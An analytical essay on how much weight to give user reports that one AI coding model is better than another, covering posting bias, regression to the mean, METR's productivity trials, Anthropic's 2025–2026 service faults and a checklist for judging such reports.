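A large gap in one user's results is still some evidence of a real difference. Suppose one model solved 70% of tasks and the other 50%, and each user gave each model a separate set of five tasks. About 16% of users would see the better model lead by three or more, compared with 5% if the models were equal. One such report from a randomly chosen user should therefore roughly triple the odds of a 20-point difference over no difference, but forum readers don't see a random sample of users.

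### Who posts, and what they tried first

Suppose 10,000 people each run the five-task comparison on two equally good models. Suppose also that 1% of those who see a gap of one task or none post about it, as do 5% of those who see a gap of two and 20% of those who see a gap of three or more. The three groups would write about 67, 116 and 203 posts respectively. More than half of the posts would describe a gap of three or more, though only a tenth of the users saw one, and equal numbers of posts would favor each model.

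A reader of the o1 and Claude threads would have found strong claims on both sides. If one model had been 20 points better for everybody, posts about large gaps would have favoured it by about 15 to 1. A fairly even split is therefore evidence against a large general advantage for either model, unless one model's fans were much keener to post. We can't tell from the split whether the disagreement came from chance or from real differences between users' tasks.

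The order in which people try the models adds another bias. In *o1 Turns Pro*, Mowshowitz advised using Sonnet for small changes and switching to o1 pro when Sonnet was failing and frustrating the user. This is sensible advice for getting work done, but following it makes o1 pro look better than it is, as happened with o1-preview when users gave it bugs that Sonnet had failed to fix. The cause is regression to the mean. When people pick out an extreme result that was partly luck, the next result tends to be closer to average.

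In the next example, some tasks are harder than others, but two models are equally good at each task. A user gives the second model only the tasks that the first has failed.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Success rate per attempt | First model fails | Second model then solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 90% | 4 | 3.6 |
| Medium | 40 | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| Hard | 20 | 20% | 16 | 3.2 |
| **Total** | **100** | **60%** | **40** | **16.8** |

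The second model seems better to the user because it solves 42% of the tasks that the first could not, but the first would also have solved 42% of them if the user had tried again in a new conversation. A long conversation full of failed fixes may be part of the problem. An OpenAI employee advised users who ran into this to send the same query in a new chat, and said they would usually see an improvement. A fair test of whether the second model is better would also retry the first in a new chat.

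Most tasks that one model fails in ten independent attempts are hard, and an equally good model would solve only about 21% of them at its first attempt. A quick success by a second model is therefore better evidence that it is more capable than it would be after fewer failures, as long as the ten failures were separate attempts and not ten messages in one confused conversation.

Users can also put the second model they try at a disadvantage. The person who started the forum thread *Why Claude Opus 4.6 works way better than Gemini 3.1 Pro High?* used Claude until the quota ran out, then switched to Gemini, which seemed far worse. Gemini got whatever work was left, possibly half finished and in code that Claude had written. Others in the thread agreed about Gemini, but several saved Claude for large jobs and gave Google's models only small ones. They may have been right that Claude was better,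 but nobody described giving both models the same task from the same starting point.

### How accurate impressions are

The calculations above assume that users know how well each model did for them. METR tested a similar assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in large public software projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

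Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

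They misjudged the effect of the tool, though they judged time reasonably well in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster, though the trial did not test this explanation.

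The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with METR's confidence interval running from 2% to 39%, but even the low end is far from the 20% speedup that the developers believed in. The developers reported their own times, and they knew their projects so well that AI could help them less than it would in unfamiliar code. Becker and colleagues think AI might well have greatly sped up work on small new projects.

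METR's trial compared working with AI to working without it, not one model to another, so it can't show that people who preferred o1 or Claude were wrong. Overrating AI would distort their comparison only if they overrated one model more than the other, for instance because it answered at once while the other took five minutes. Someone who gives both models the same bug can also compare the results directly, whereas METR's developers did each task only once and had to imagine doing it the other way.

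METR's attempt to repeat the trial also had selection problems. In February, METR (2026) reported on 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

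METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the pay had also fallen to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI would probably have helped most with those tasks. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

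User reports also depend on how the question is worded. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent said AI made tasks three times as fast. On three questions about how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times. Both can be true if people use AI to build things they would not otherwise have thought worth the time. A user who calls one model "far better" may likewise mean it gets more done, even if little of the extra work matters.

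METR examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

### The case for user reports

User reports still contain information that benchmarks lack. Mowshowitz told readers to try the models and mostly ignore the scores. He called evaluations "negative selection" for practical purposes, presumably meaning that a bad score can rule a model out but a good score can't show that it will be useful.

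A user's own tasks are a better sample of that user's future work than any benchmark. They are rarely in the training data, unless the user works on public code. Someone who gives a model 20 tasks a day will have tried 1,200 after 60 working days, more than twice the number in SWE-bench Verified. But few people record the results, so most are left with only an impression of how well the model did.

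Long use also reveals things that short tests rarely measure, such as whether code is still easy to change a month later. One developer found that turning on Claude 3.7's reasoning mode did not improve its answers, but that reading the reasoning helped find mistakes in the team's prompts and tools, a benefit that a benchmark scoring only answers would not measure.

User reports and benchmarks also conflict less often than people suppose. When the founder of the security start-up complained that new models had brought little improvement, an AI safety researcher replied that this was unsurprising. The researcher wrote that o1 was "quite a bad agent" without specialised scaffolding, and that the benchmarks mostly showed this. The researcher pointed to METR's results and said that Anthropic's models were generally better at real coding and as agents, and tended to do slightly better in use than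 their scores suggested.

This is a good reply because METR had published its o1 results before the founder wrote. Had the results come later, the reply would be weaker, since anyone can search hundreds of benchmarks for one that fits a given experience. The founder's experience was useful evidence against judging o1 by its mathematics scores, but weaker evidence against benchmarks in general.

### Faults in a running service

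A benchmark usually tests a model once, around its release. Users work with the model every day and sometimes notice a real fault before the company does.

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude had become worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that Anthropic eventually found in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code. The third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next piece of text.

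The routing fault began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. One user could therefore get repeated poor answers while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing, and both could report their experience accurately.

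Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The problem would also have been hard to see in an average success rate. Suppose a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the average success rate would fall by 0.16 points, and if 16% were, it would fall by 3.2 points. Detecting the smaller drop reliably would take hundreds of thousands of attempts or more, and detecting the larger one would take thousands. In its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the faults.

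Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found one of the August faults notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. In April 2024, when users said that Claude 3 had declined since its launch, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that the model file and the software were exactly the same (quoted in Willison, 2024). The later faults show that errors in the surrounding systems can make answers worse even when the model file is unchanged.

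Regression to the mean can make a model seem to get worse. In the five-task example, 7.8% of users see the model solve all five tasks. If the model doesn't change, it will solve three of their next five on average, and some of these users will conclude that the company has weakened it. People may also start to notice a model's flaws as they get used to it, an explanation that Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raised when complaints about Claude returned the following spring.

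Those complaints included both good and bad evidence. VentureBeat (2026) describes a widely shared claim that Claude Opus 4.6 had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% on a test for made-up answers, and from second place to tenth. But the earlier run used six tasks and the later one used 30. On the six tasks they shared, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that drop seemed to come from one result that nobody had repeated.

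Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, had better evidence. She analysed the logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions and argued that since February the model had been reasoning less, stopping early more often and editing code before researching the problem. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed her main conclusion. He said that one change she cited only hid the reasoning, but he acknowledged that Anthropic had changed the default settings.

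Later in April, Anthropic confirmed that users had noticed something real. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products:

| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that seemed less intelligent |
| Faulty clearing of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition after a session had been idle for an hour |
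| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic said that the reports were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that its internal tests had not reproduced the problems. The company had tested the instruction to write less for weeks and found nothing wrong. One test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop.

The users were therefore right that the product had become worse. Many also believed that Anthropic had weakened the model on purpose to save computing power, which the company denied and outsiders could not check. The account does not fully explain Laurenzo's complaint, because the decline in her logs began in February, before any of the three changes. Cherny had pointed to another change to a default setting, on 9 February, which may explain the earlier decline.

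Anthropic reported no effect on developers who used the models through its API, the interface for other companies' programs. A tester who ran a benchmark through the API in late March would have found nothing wrong, while people using Claude Code were struggling. Similarly, an OpenAI employee said that the company doesn't change a fixed model in its API after release. The employee said that ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent can change through new instructions, tools or default reasoning times, and that the release notes don't list every small change.

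Outsiders can monitor a service, but doing it well is expensive. One public tracker runs Claude Code on 50 SWE-bench tasks a day. Even if the tasks stay the same, random variation in the model's answers gives the daily score a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. A co-author of SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five runs would reduce the standard error to at most 1.3 points, but would take 30 times as many attempts. The tracker's developers estimated that even their 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices.

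For most people, a sudden rise in complaints is a more practical warning sign. Bad luck and growing familiarity affect users at different times and produce a steady trickle of complaints, while a fault affects many people in the same week. A viral post can also cause a sudden rise, so the most useful reports are specific, predate the post, and include examples that others can reproduce.

### Questions to ask about a report

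The answers to seven questions show how much weight a claim that "A is far better than B" deserves.

| Question | What makes the report stronger |
|---|---|
| Which version? | It gives the exact snapshot or the date, and the product used |
| Which settings? | It states the reasoning effort, tools and instructions for both models |
| What task? | It describes the work closely enough for readers to compare it with their own |
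| How many trials? | It counts successes and failures, including the dull ones |
| Were the tasks the same? | Both models started from the same files and the same brief, in new conversations |
| Was it blind? | The user judged the answers before learning which model wrote them |
| When did the user choose the test? | The user chose the tasks and the standard for success before seeing any results |

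It can be hard to tell which model produced an answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how, in 2026, Anthropic's own apps sent some prompts for Claude Fable 5 to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 when an automatic filter flagged them as sensitive. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so a tester who did not search the logs could have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

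Among the early reports on o1 pro, William's does fairly well on these questions. He named the version, and he had already been using the painful rewrite it completed to test other leading models, so he had not picked the task because o1 pro did well on it. But he tested only one file, knew which model he was using, and did not say how many attempts each model had. His report is good evidence that o1 pro could complete a task that the earlier models he tried had failed, but weak evidence of how often it would outperform them on other work.
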